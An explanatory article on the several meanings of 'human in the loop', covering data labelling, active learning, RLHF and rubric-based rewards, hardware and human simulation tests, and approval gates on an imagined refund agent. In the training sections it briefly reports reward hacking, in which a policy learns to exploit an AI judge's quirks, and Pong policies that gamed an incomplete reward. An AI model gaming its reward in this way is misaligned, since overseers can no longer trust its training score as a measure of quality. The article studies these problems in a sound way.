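# What "human in the loop" means in machine learning, testing and operations

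## Three loops a person can be in

"Human in the loop", often abbreviated HITL, describes an automated system in which a person takes some part. Machine-learning developers, simulation engineers, software vendors, military planners and lawmakers all use the phrase, but not always to mean the same thing. The person may label the data from which a model learns, take part in a simulated test, or approve or stop what a running system does.

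Current definitions tend to cover all of this. *Human In The Loop*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, describes a person who supplies "judgment, validation, or corrective input" that a system cannot reliably produce by itself, and it applies the term to machine learning, control systems, simulation and decision support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes giving feedback, validating output, making decisions and labelling data in a single definition. These activities give very different protection. For example, a person who only labelled data cannot stop a later payment.

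### What makes something a loop

A thermostat is the usual everyday example of a feedback loop. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller compares it with the setting and turns on the boiler if the room is too cold, and the sensor then measures the new temperature. The effect of each action informs the next. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of a companion site to a control-engineering textbook, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. The system is "closed loop" when the connections form a cycle and "open loop" when something breaks the cycle. A boiler on a timer is open loop because it runs for the set time regardless of the room's temperature.

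A person can be at various points on this path. Someone who reads a thermometer and works the boiler by hand does the controller's whole job, while someone who only presses a button to let the boiler fire does a small part of it. Someone who gets a weekly email with the temperatures is not on the path, although in ordinary speech that person is "in the loop" too. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think this everyday sense causes a good deal of harm. A person in an information loop knows what is going on but usually isn't expected to do anything about it. In a control loop, information flows one way and instructions flow back, which normally changes what is done.

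### A refund agent

Suppose a shop handles refunds with an AI agent, a system built on an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. This agent can look up orders, pay money and write to customers. The shop trained it on 5,000 past cases that staff had labelled as deserving a refund or not. Before launch, 20 employees tried it out in a simulation. It now receives 1,000 requests a day, pays refunds of up to $200 by itself, and holds the 60 larger requests until an employee approves them.

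The shop is invented but plausible. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* suggests refund approval as a suitable job for an agent. It also lists "authorizing large refunds", cancelling orders and making payments among the actions that should trigger human oversight.

The refund agent passes through three loops. The *training loop* is the repeated cycle in which data or feedback changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The training program gives the model a past case, compares its answer with the staff member's label, adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the answer closer to the label, and moves on to the next case. Here the staff finished their work before the cycle began, but in other designs people keep giving feedback. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives the example of marking an email as spam, which makes the user one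 of many people whose clicks keep correcting the mail filter. Wilson and colleagues, who distrust most talk of loops, accept that this kind of learning is one, but add that such loops are "not designed to provide oversight". This is true of the refund agent, because the labels shaped how it judges refunds but give nobody a way to refuse a bad one.

The *test loop* is the cycle in which a system, or part of one, acts on a simulated world and receives its responses. The shop set up a copy of its order system with made-up orders and no connection to a bank. The 20 employees played customers. They complained, the agent answered or paid out pretend money, and they responded, sometimes by arguing. Their part ended before the first real customer wrote in. The flight simulator is the best-known example of a test loop. According to IEEE, its use for practising emergencies too dangerous to attempt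 in a real aircraft dates to the 1960s. Confusingly, engineers also use the abbreviation HITL for putting real devices into simulations.

The *operating loop* is the cycle in which a deployed system takes in information, decides and acts on the real world. For example, an agent receives a request, looks up the order, decides on a refund and makes a tool call, which is a request to run software, here the payment program. It then uses the result to choose its next step. Wilson and colleagues doubt that decision systems contain any such loop, because the outcome of a decision does not normally flow back to the sources of its information. That is a fair description of a program that scores a loan application once and stops, but it fits agents less well. OpenAI describes an agent's run as typically a loop that continues until it meets an exit condition, such as a finished answer, an error or a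 maximum number of turns.

The shop has added an approval gate to the operating loop for refunds above $200, so these refunds cannot happen until a person consents. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* uses the phrase in this sense: "Approvals are the human-in-the-loop path for tool calls." The run pauses instead of executing the call, the developer's software can store the paused run for as long as the review takes, and the same run resumes once the reviewer decides.

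The refund agent therefore "has a human in the loop" in three senses, which involve different people at different times. The phrase would still be true if the shop removed the approval gate, because staff labeled the cases and employees took part in the test. Even with the gate, the agent handles 940 of the 1,000 daily requests without anyone's approval. If all 940 ended in a refund at the limit, the agent would pay out $188,000 a day on its own.

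### Four questions to ask of the phrase

Four questions recover most of what the phrase leaves out:

1. Which loop is the person in?
2. What does the person contribute?
3. What happens if the person is absent?
4. Does the contribution come before the action takes effect?

Wilson and colleagues recommend questions similar to the opening pair. They tell readers to ask whether the context is training or inference (running a trained model) and, if it is inference, what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. Simulated tests need a separate answer, because the people in them might not change the model or affect a real decision.

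The person in the loop can contribute very little. In Rahwan's account, the human spots and corrects misbehaviour, and is accountable if the system causes harm. The accountable person may be a drone operator in a tight control loop, but may also belong to what he calls "a much slower loop", such as the programmers who develop an autonomous vehicle over several years. Under a definition this broad, almost every system has a human in the loop. The approver may not even be human. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a run pauses so that "a person or policy" can approve or reject the action, and a policy can be a rule in software. The sample code on the same page approves every held action automatically, presumably as a stand-in for the review screen that a developer would build. If a developer copied it unchanged, nobody would review the actions.

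Asking what happens when the person is absent separates two arrangements that look alike on a normal working day. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that "human in the loop" covers both an annotator whom a learning system keeps asking for labels and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. For running systems, they propose a causal test. The person is a gate if the process cannot produce an output without them, and a switch if the process runs by default and they can only step in to change it. Engineers often call the person at the switch a human on the loop, meaning someone who can override a running system by stopping or changing actions that do not need their consent.

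Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with a well-known scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. If the human is away, the computer therefore does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. Designers have to decide in advance what happens when nobody responds, and you can't tell from the phrase "human in the loop" what they chose. For sensitive cybersecurity work, for instance, OpenAI advises developers to make the system "fail closed", so that the action does not run if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable.

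The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process, as Baum and Laux stress. The shop's approver is a gate if the process is "refunds over $200", but not if it is all refunds, because most refunds happen without approval. The test also doesn't measure how carefully the person reviews each case. A mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it becomes, so an employee who clicks through all 60 refunds in a minute passes the test as well as one who reads every file.

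Timing matters only in whether the person can act before the output takes effect. Baum and Laux say explicitly that elapsed time is irrelevant. If the shop held its large refunds all day and released them after a review at six o'clock, the review would be slow but would still come before the payments. If a manager instead read a log of the payments the next morning, the manager could lower the limit for that day but couldn't stop the payments already made.

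Put to the refund agent, the questions get these answers:

| Question | Staff who labelled cases | Employees in the simulation | Employee who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which loop? | Training loop | Test loop | Operating loop |
| What contribution? | The right answer to a past case | A customer's behaviour | Consent to one payment |
| What if nobody is there? | The shop has no labels to train on; an agent already trained runs on | The trial cannot go ahead, though the shop could still launch | The refund waits |
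| Before the action takes effect? | Yes, but on other cases | Yes, but with no real money | Yes, for 60 requests in 1,000 |

### How one phrase came to cover all this

*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) is the fullest attempt to trace the phrase. Anderson and Fort searched by hand for many combinations of its words, mainly in the Internet Archive, which holds old reports that journal indexes miss, and secondarily in Google Scholar. The earliest clear printed use they found is in a passage on target tracking in a 1958 Naval Research Laboratory report, though they suspect that engineers had been saying it since the 1940s. The idea appears in a 1954 paper by Birmingham and Taylor, who were working on the precision and stability of missile fire control. The human in this loop was a part of the machine, but no fixed mathematical description could capture how people behave, because they adapt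 to whatever controls they get. Birmingham and Taylor wanted the operator's task to be, where practicable, "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", which only makes a signal stronger.

Anderson and Fort then list the later meanings by the year of the earliest publication they found for each. By 1979 the phrase could refer to a person making choices that a calculating system could not yet make efficiently, by 1985 to an operator hidden inside a supposedly automated system, by 1988 to a simulation with people acting in real time, and by 1993 to the training of an algorithm. By 1993 some authors also used it for any involvement with a computer system. The last entry is from 2019, when a European expert group applied the phrase to the ability to intervene in every decision cycle. Anderson and Fort searched by hand, so any of these meanings may be older than its listed date. The table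 shows that new meanings were added without replacing the old ones, and Anderson and Fort found almost no argument about this among the people using them. Several of the meanings now apply at once to the user of an AI agent. As Mitchell and colleagues describe it, the user is supposed to prevent unintended harm, a duty with roots in aviation, and to authorise consequential actions, as in the debate over autonomous weapons, while developers may use the same user's clicks to train the next model.

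### Component or overseer

Anderson and Fort see two opposed pictures of the human in the loop. The human is either a component that engineers should simplify and, when a mechanism can do the job, replace, or an overseer who stands outside the system. Both roles existed in the 1950s, when the operator might also monitor the machine for safety, but Birmingham and Taylor kept them separate and meant the component when they spoke of the loop. Recent writers on AI ethics use the same words to mean the overseer. Anderson and Fort call the result a logical contradiction, because people keep removing themselves from automated systems wherever they can while trying to build an ethics on their place in those systems. They would prefer to drop the vocabulary, and they offer a scale for rating how far people take part in making a technology.

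"Contradiction" is probably too strong a word, because a shop can consistently want fewer clerks and firmer control of its agent. The two aims conflict when one person is both component and overseer, as at the refund agent's approval gate. The employee there is a component because no large refund goes out without their click, and is also the only overseer those refunds have. If the shop raises the limit from $200 to $500, it removes a delay caused by the employee as a component, but also gives up a safeguard the employee provided as an overseer. OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight of high-risk actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", which treats the approver as an overseer for now and a component to remove later.

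## People who label data and give feedback during training

The staff who labelled the refund agent's 5,000 past cases had the simplest job in a training loop. They supplied answers for cases someone else had chosen, and the training program ran after they had finished. Other designs take less of people's time or give them more say in the training. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts these designs by who controls the learning process. In active learning the system stays in control, in interactive machine learning the system and its users work more closely together, and in machine teaching subject experts take control.

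### Labelling in bulk

To get labels in bulk, a developer collects examples, writes instructions and gives both to a group of workers. The developer then trains the program on most of the labeled examples and tests it on the rest. Rahwan calls this a "simple form of HITL ML" (human-in-the-loop machine learning) and credits it with the benchmarks behind major advances in computer vision.

Labelling data by hand can be slow. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) reports that marking the words in a recording can take ten times as long as the recording itself. Marking the individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for a minute of speech. Much of this work is also redundant. Once a shop has 300 labelled cases of customers returning an unopened parcel within two days, another one adds very little information.

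### Active learning

Active learning tries to spend labels only where they help. In its most common form it works like this:

1. The program trains a first model on a few labelled cases.
2. It runs the model on a large pool of unlabelled cases.
3. It selects the case whose label the model predicts with the least certainty.
4. A person labels that case.
5. The program adds the case to the training data, retrains the model and returns to step 2.

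The rule in step 3 is called *uncertainty sampling*, a name from Lewis and Gale's *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. With two possible labels, the program picks the case whose predicted probability is nearest 0.5. If the refund model gives three customers chances of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.20 of deserving a refund, the staff member gets the file of the customer at 0.55.

With more than two labels, "least certain" can mean several things. Suppose the labels are "refund", "refuse" and "ask for a photo", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for one customer and 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 for another. A program that picks the case with the lowest top probability chooses the second customer. If it instead picks the case with the smallest gap between the top two labels, it chooses the first, where the gap is only 0.05. If it picks the case with the highest entropy,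 a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over all the labels, it chooses the second. Settles found mixed results in comparisons of the three rules, though all of them generally beat picking cases at random.

Uncertainty sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In one of Settles's examples, a program learned to tell baseball messages from hockey messages. After 30 labels, it was right 81% of the time with uncertainty sampling and 73% with random selection. Lewis and Gale cut the labels needed for a newswire task by as much as 500-fold, though that was their best reported case and not a typical one.

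In active learning, the person only answers the program's questions. A staff member who has noticed a new kind of fraud can't bring it up unless the program happens to select such a case. The questions may also not make sense. Settles describes an experiment by Lang and Baum in which the program generated images of handwritten characters for people to identify, and many of the images contained no recognizable symbol. Drawing questions from a pool of real cases avoids this problem. Active learning doesn't need a person, either. The usual term for whoever or whatever supplies the label is "oracle", and in another of Settles's examples the oracle is a laboratory robot that tests whether a yeast strain grows.

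### How much a well-chosen label saves

The standard example is finding a threshold on a line. Suppose staff grant every return up to a certain time after delivery and refuse every later one. Given only that the cut-off lies between day 0 and day 100, the program has to find it to within one day, or 1% of the line.

With binary search, the program always queries the middle of the remaining range. If the true cut-off is day 30, it queries day 50 and gets a refusal, so the cut-off is earlier. It then queries day 25 and gets a refund, so the cut-off is later. Each answer halves the range, and after seven answers the range is 100/128 of a day, or about 19 hours. If the shop labels requests at random instead, most fall far from day 30 and their labels add no new information about the cut-off. The shop needs on the order of 100 random labels before the nearest refund and the nearest refusal are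 likely to be about a day from the cut-off. Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* gives the general result that, for an error of ε, random labelling needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while binary search needs only about the logarithm of that number.

This works because the answers contain no mistakes. If a tired employee mistakenly grants the request at day 50, binary search permanently discards the half of the line that contains the cut-off. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) warns that plain binary search works badly with even slightly noisy labels. A more careful program keeps a probability for every possible cut-off. After each answer, it raises the probabilities on one side and lowers them on the other, without ruling any out. It then asks about the point that divides the total probability in half.

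In *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, Castro and Nowak give a guarantee for a version of this method. If each label is right at least 90% of the time, their formula puts the expected error below 0.01 after 48 labels, compared with about seven when every label is right. The error still shrinks exponentially as labels are added, but each label reduces it by much less.

The saving shrinks further when the hard cases are hard for people too. Staff may all agree about day 5 and day 90 but split almost evenly around day 30, and active learning sends them the cases around day 30. Castro and Nowak analyse what happens when labels approach a coin flip near the cut-off. If they do so at a steady rate, the extra classification error falls in proportion to 1/n with active learning and 1/n^(2/3) with random sampling, where n is the number of labels. Ignoring constants, an extra error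 of 0.01 takes about 100 labels with active learning and 1,000 with random sampling. This saving is still useful, but it is no longer exponential. If people's answers stay close to a coin flip over a wide enough stretch of the line, the saving almost disappears.

On more complicated problems, active learning may not reduce the number of labels needed, even when every label is right. In Dasgupta's example, points lie around a circle, and exactly one of them may differ from the rest. In the worst case, finding it takes a label for every point, but for an average target in the same example, the number of labels again grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

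### Interactive machine learning and machine teaching

In interactive machine learning, a person watches the model's output, corrects something, sees what changed and decides what to correct next. For example, an employee might drag complaints into folders while the program keeps re-sorting the rest. If the program groups complaints about lost parcels with those about late ones, the employee separates a few, and the program adjusts the others. The employee can also correct complaints that the program would never have selected for review.

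The boundaries are not very firm. Rahwan describes the spam filter as an active learning system, but the recipient chooses which emails to flag. Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues propose classifying systems by who has control, which would put the filter closer to interactive learning. Rahwan also lists a crisis-counselling service whose software classifies callers' messages and shows the results to a counsellor in real time. As described, the counsellor uses the model's output but doesn't train the model, so this is a human in the loop during operation, even though Rahwan lists it under machine learning.

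In machine teaching, the expert runs the process. An experienced refunds manager would decide what the agent has to learn, choose examples that show it, order them from easy to awkward, test the result, add cases where it fails and decide when it is good enough. For requests made between day 0 and day 100, a manager who knows the cut-off needs only two labels: a refund just before day 30 and a refusal just after it. A manager who can state the rule that exactly would do better to write it into the software, so machine teaching is useful when experts know good examples but can't fully state the rule behind them.

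### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

All these methods suit tasks where somebody can state the right answer. There is no single right reply to an angry customer, but most people can say which of two replies is better. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses such comparisons. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the *policy*) produces an output, receives a number (the *reward*) and changes its parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In RLHF, the reward comes from a second model, the *reward model*, which has learned to predict people's choices.

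First, the policy produces two replies to the same message, A and B, and a person picks the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score, r(A) and r(B), and turns the scores into a prediction with the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so only the gap between the scores matters. If the gap is zero, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores 1.1 more than B, exp(−1.1) is about 0.33, and 1/1.33 is 0.75, so it predicts that people will choose A three times out of four. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%.

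Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 75% and the person chose A, the penalty is 0.29. If the person chose B, the penalty is 1.39, and training changes the model's parameters more.

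The policy then replies to new messages, the reward model scores the replies, and the training program adjusts the policy to raise the scores. People are no longer involved at this stage unless the developer collects new comparisons. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the scores, which grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, because the reward model becomes unreliable for replies unlike those that people compared.

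In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this method up to deep neural networks. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, then chose the better clip, called it a tie or said they couldn't compare the two. With 700 comparisons per task, the program nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more uneven. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the programs did.

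Christiano and colleagues also combined RLHF with a form of active learning. They trained several reward models and showed raters the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, although on some tasks this worked less well than choosing clips at random. To test whether the timing of feedback mattered, they replaced the raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. When the program gave all its feedback at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some of the resulting policies avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

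Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. The first stage of training used some 13,000 prompts paired with example answers, most of which the contractors wrote. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt and at least 200,000 in all. The last stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

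Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and for most comparisons only one contractor gave an opinion. The reward model therefore learned a mix of preferences, mostly those of English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers also influenced the result by writing the instructions and answering the contractors' questions about difficult cases.

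### What now does the rating

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two newer sources of reward besides human feedback. The first is an automatic check, which suits mathematics and programming because software can compare an answer with a known solution. The refund agent's developers could use such a check to confirm that the agent refunded the price on the order. The second is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer.

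*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a rubric becomes a reward. Each prompt has its own criteria, each with a weight, which is negative for things the answer should avoid. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the program combines the results into a number between 0 and 1. In a simple version for the refund agent, stating the amount might have a weight of 3 and giving a payment date a weight of 2. A reply that stated the amount but no date would score 3/5, or 0.6.

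When training uses rubrics, people write scoring criteria instead of rating answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts and about 3,000 criteria vetted by experts, an average of 7.44 per prompt. A Google Gemini model then did all the scoring during 50 training steps, for about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell.

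An AI judge can also depend on human choices. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains both the judge and the model that writes its rubrics on pairwise preference data, so that their scores reproduce the order in which people ranked the answers. Even when checking is fully automatic, people still decide what to reward. Software can check whether a sum is right, but according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, that check does not determine whether style or length should also count, or by how much.

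A policy can also learn to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it makes the training score a poor guide to quality. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats a rising score as guaranteed, and says the rise alone can't show whether the policy improved or "merely learned the referee's quirks". As a check, two other AI models graded the answers without seeing the rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead trains with several AI judges and uses their disagreement as part of the reward signal. In both cases, AI models do a job that a second human rater used to do.

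These experiments show that a model can be trained without a person rating each answer. They don't measure how many human ratings the large laboratories still buy, and that number probably differs between coding and conversation, because answers are easier to test in coding. The experiments also make "human in the loop" harder to interpret, because a developer whose experts wrote 3,000 criteria could fairly claim human involvement in training even if no person had judged any of the model's answers.

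### What 5,000 labels assure

Training feedback changes how a model tends to behave across many cases, including ones no labeller has seen. Suppose the staff's labels reduce the refund agent's wrong payments from 5% to 1% of the 940 requests it handles alone each day. That would prevent about 38 wrong payments a day, leaving about nine instead of 47. An approval gate that covers only the 60 largest requests could not have prevented any of those 38.

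But the labellers can't stop any of the nine that remain. When the agent is about to pay a false claim, the system doesn't consult the employee who earlier labelled a similar case as undeserving. That label only made such payments less likely. The employee may have left the company, and most people who label data for a model have no part in running it. Some do, such as approvers at a shop that reuses their corrections as training data, but they can block a payment because of the approval gate, not because they labelled data.

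The assurance also depends on what the labels covered. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes went along with a question's false premise. They suspect this happened because few training prompts contained one. If none of the 5,000 past cases involved a faked photograph of a broken vase, the staff's labels give little reason to expect the agent to spot one.

A model can also generalize too far from feedback. The contractors were told to reward humility about uncertain facts, and Ouyang and colleagues think this is partly why InstructGPT hedged when the answer was plain. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unknown factors to say. The contractors had no chance to correct this answer before the model gave it.

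To judge how well the labeling worked, a buyer should therefore ask for error rates on cases kept out of training, especially recent and unusual ones. These rates are much more informative than the number of labels or labelers.

### Is training feedback a form of control?

One could object that this understates the labellers' role. Christiano and colleagues call the rater a "human overseer" and present their method as a way to cut the cost of human oversight. Ouyang and colleagues say their results suggest that InstructGPT is "easier to control" than GPT-3. Training also fits the engineering idea of a feedback loop quite well, since people's judgements of the policy's behaviour change how it behaves next. Training influences every action the agent takes, while an approver reviews only a few.

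Raters control the policy while training lasts, but they don't approve the agent's individual actions. The people who rated clips for Christiano and colleagues never had to approve a move in a game, and couldn't have done so because they saw less than 1% of the play. The endless rallies in Pong, where a program stood in for the raters, show what can go wrong when feedback stops too early. Training an agent well, like training a new clerk well, gives a shop good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it doesn't mean a second person approves what the agent does.

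The company training a model has far more control over it than any single labeller, because the company writes the instructions, chooses the prompts and decides when to release the model. A labeller's choice is one of hundreds of thousands, and the reward model may end up predicting the opposite. The company can also retrain a model that misbehaves, but that takes new data and another training run. In the meantime, a model that makes payments, for example, will keep making them unless somebody switches it off.

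Some of the control passes to whoever writes the prompt. InstructGPT follows instructions better than GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually follow instructions even when the result could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Some customers who message the refund agent want money they are not owed. If its developers have trained it mainly to be helpful, the customers the shop most needs to refuse may find it easiest to control.

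## Hardware and people in simulation tests

Testing gives people evidence of how a system behaves, and much of it happens in a test loop, where a simulated world replaces the real one. If the whole loop is software, engineers can run it thousands of times overnight. They add a real device or person when they don't trust a model to stand in for one. A *hardware-in-the-loop test* connects a real device to a simulation of the rest of its world. In a *human-in-the-loop simulation*, a real person acts while the simulation runs. Engineers abbreviate both terms as HITL.

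### A real controller and a simulated drone

A drone's flight controller is a small circuit board that reads the sensors and sets the speed of the motors. Testing a new one in the air is risky because a fault can destroy the drone, and engineers can't produce a sudden gust on demand. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they use the real board and simulate the drone and the air around it. In the set-up described in *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)*, from the documentation of the PX4 drone autopilot, the board runs its normal flight software but doesn't start any real sensors, and a USB cable links it to a computer that simulates the drone. The set-up also disables the motors, according to MathWorks' *PX4 Hardware-in-the-Loop System Architecture*.

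The simulator then sends the board the readings that the sensors would have given, and the board sends back motor commands. If a simulated gust tips the drone to the left, the next readings show the tilt, the board commands more thrust on the left, and the simulator calculates how quickly the drone levels out. *Plant* is the engineering term for whatever a controller acts on. Here the plant is the drone, and in a test of a thermostat it would be the boiler and the house.

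Bélanger, Venne and Paquin (2010), in *The What, Where and Why of Real-Time Simulation*, explain what the simulator has to do. All three worked for Opal-RT, a company that sells such simulators. Simulated time moves forward in steps of equal length, and in each step the simulator:

1. reads the controller's signals and sends out its own;
2. solves the equations that describe the plant;
3. exchanges results with any other computers that share the simulation;
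4. waits for the next step to begin.

A hardware-in-the-loop simulation has to run in real time because the controller is a real device running at its normal speed. If the simulation finishes a step early, it has to wait before starting the next one, whereas an ordinary simulation would continue immediately. The connection to the controller can also matter. PX4's documentation says a network connection can be used instead of USB, but that Wi-Fi is usually not reliable enough.

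### When a 1 ms step takes 1.3 ms

Suppose each step represents 1 millisecond of flight, but the computer needs 1.3 milliseconds to compute it. The sensor readings then reach the board late. Engineers call this an *overrun*, and Bélanger and colleagues consider a real-time simulation erroneous if one occurs.

If the simulator falls behind, 1,000 steps represent 1 second of flight but take 1.3 seconds to run. Suppose the drone is flying towards a wall and has to start braking within 1 second to stop in time, but a fault makes its controller take 1.1 seconds to react. Only about 0.85 seconds of simulated flight pass in that time, so the simulated drone stops short of the wall and the controller passes the test. A real drone with the same controller would brake 0.1 seconds too late and crash.

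An overrun can also make a good controller fail the test. Some controllers estimate distance by multiplying the drone's speed by the time on their own clock. At 10 metres a second, such a controller would calculate that the drone had flown 13 metres when the simulated drone had flown only 10. Either way, the engineers have tested the controller with a simulated drone that takes 30% longer to do everything than a real one would.

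A simulated controller could wait for the simulated drone, but a real one can't, so the engineers have to simplify the model, buy a faster computer or lengthen the step. A step of 1.5 milliseconds would leave 0.2 milliseconds to spare, but longer steps capture fast events less accurately. Bélanger and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, keeping the step shorter than 5% to 10% of the system's smallest time constant, which is roughly how long its fastest part takes to respond. By that rule, a 1.5-millisecond step is suitable only if the fastest part takes at least 15 to 30 milliseconds. Mechanical systems often allow steps of 1 to 10 milliseconds, whereas some power electronics need steps of less than 250 nanoseconds.

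A simulation can finish every step on time and still be slightly wrong. The simulator reads the controller's signals once per step, so a switch that closes halfway through a step has no effect until the next step begins. Bélanger and colleagues show how this distorts the current in a simulated power converter. Better simulators have input cards that record when the switch closed, so the software can correct for the delay.

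### From model to hardware

Engineers usually reach the hardware test last, after cheaper tests in which less of the controller is real. Design & Reuse, an electronics trade site, and MathWorks, which makes simulation software, describe the usual stages:

| Test | What stands in for the controller | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | A model of the control algorithm | Whether the algorithm works at all |
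| Software in the loop | The code written or generated from that model | Whether the code does what the model did |
| Processor in the loop | The same code on the type of chip the product will use | Whether the results still match on that chip |
| Hardware in the loop | The controller's own hardware and software | Whether the device works with live signals, on time |

All four tests simulate the plant. The early tests are good for running many cases. Bélanger and colleagues point out that a software-in-the-loop test has no outside device to keep up with, so it can run a large number of random cases faster than real time. The hardware test is slower, but it can expose faults in the wiring, the timing or the chip that simulated code would never reveal. It also lets engineers try extreme events that would be dangerous or impossible to stage with a real plant.

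The Austrian Institute of Technology's *Closed-Loop Testing* describes its three levels as a simplification, with many intermediate forms. A later stage also doesn't always cover more of the product. PX4's hardware test runs the standard flight software on the real board, but some core modules skip part of their normal work in this mode, so PX4's software-in-the-loop test runs more of the standard code.

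### A real person in a simulated world

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation (M&S) Glossary* (2011) gives "human-in-the-loop" two meanings, neither of which requires anyone to supervise a machine. One is a model that needs human interaction while it runs. The other is a simulation in which at least one person either operates the simulator directly or does an important supporting job. A trainee pilot in a flight simulator fits both. A colleague who plays the air traffic controller over the radio would also count, even though nobody is training or assessing them.

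A simulation must keep pace with a person just as it must with hardware, because a pilot can't fly at half speed while the computer catches up. The Army Modeling and Simulation Office's *Modeling & Simulation Glossary* therefore groups human-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop simulations together as simulations whose time must keep a fixed relation to actual time.

ACM SIGSIM's *Human-in-the-Loop Modeling and Simulation*, from a professional group for simulation specialists, lists two purposes for these simulations, training people and evaluating a proposed design. In training, which here is unrelated to the training loop, a pilot practises an engine failure until the response is automatic, and the aircraft's design stays as it was. When the simulation is used to evaluate a design, the pilot's mistakes are useful information about it, and the design may change as a result. If six out of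 eight pilots reach for the wrong lever, the designers should probably move the lever. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, notes that finding such problems during development saves the cost of a redesign after the system is in use.

A session can serve both training and evaluation, but the two purposes conflict. Training is meant to give participants practice, but in an evaluation, participants who have got used to the simulator may make a poor design look better than it is.

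### Air taxis and air traffic controllers

NASA and Joby Aviation, which is developing electric air taxis, ran a simulation to evaluate a set of procedures for fitting air taxis into the busy airspace around Dallas. It took place at Future Flight Central, a virtual control tower at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Active and retired air traffic controllers took part, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA and Joby show off air traffic simulation tech for 'flying taxi'*, and Joby supplied the air-taxi schedules, which it based on market analysis and expected demand. The controllers worked under two sets of conditions, one representing early operations, with named routes and shorter radio exchanges, and the other a later stage with dedicated corridors. The researchers measured how much traffic the controllers could handle and asked them about their workload.

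The main result, according to the aviation news site The Air Current, was that fairly simple changes to procedures could let some of the busiest US airports take 40 to 55 air-taxi operations an hour, or one every 65 to 90 seconds, without disrupting other traffic or overwhelming the controllers.

A NASA researcher said the simulation "validates the idea" that air taxis can safely join the airspace at scale. The simulation is good evidence about workload and traffic flow, because experienced controllers did the job they would do in a real tower. It is much weaker evidence about rare accidents, which a few days of simulated traffic would be unlikely to produce. Another limitation is that the schedules came from a company that hopes to fly them.

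*Workload considerations in Urban Air Mobility*, an earlier NASA study by Edwards, Verma and Keeler, shows why researchers measure controllers' workload as well as traffic. Controllers handled fewer aircraft under current procedures, and less radio communication was associated with lower workload. Changing the routes was associated with more traffic but not necessarily with lower workload, so counting aircraft alone would have made the new routes look like a clear improvement.

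### HITL, HIL and other abbreviations

The Defense Department's glossary expands HITL as both "Human-In-The-Loop" and "Hardware-In-The-Loop". A glossary from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS lists HIL, HWIL and HITL for hardware, and HITL and HuITL for humans. In PX4's documentation, HITL always means hardware. A person can take part through an optional joystick, but the test is still called HITL if the drone flies a planned mission without human input.

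HITL can mean different things within one organization. NASA's researchers called the air-taxi simulation "human in the loop" because of the controllers. *Uncrewed Aerial System Traffic Management Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, a NASA manuscript on drone traffic, uses the abbreviation for "Hardware in the Loop (HITL) vehicles", of which the researchers had seven. People also took part in the drone simulation, so "human in the loop" would have described it too.
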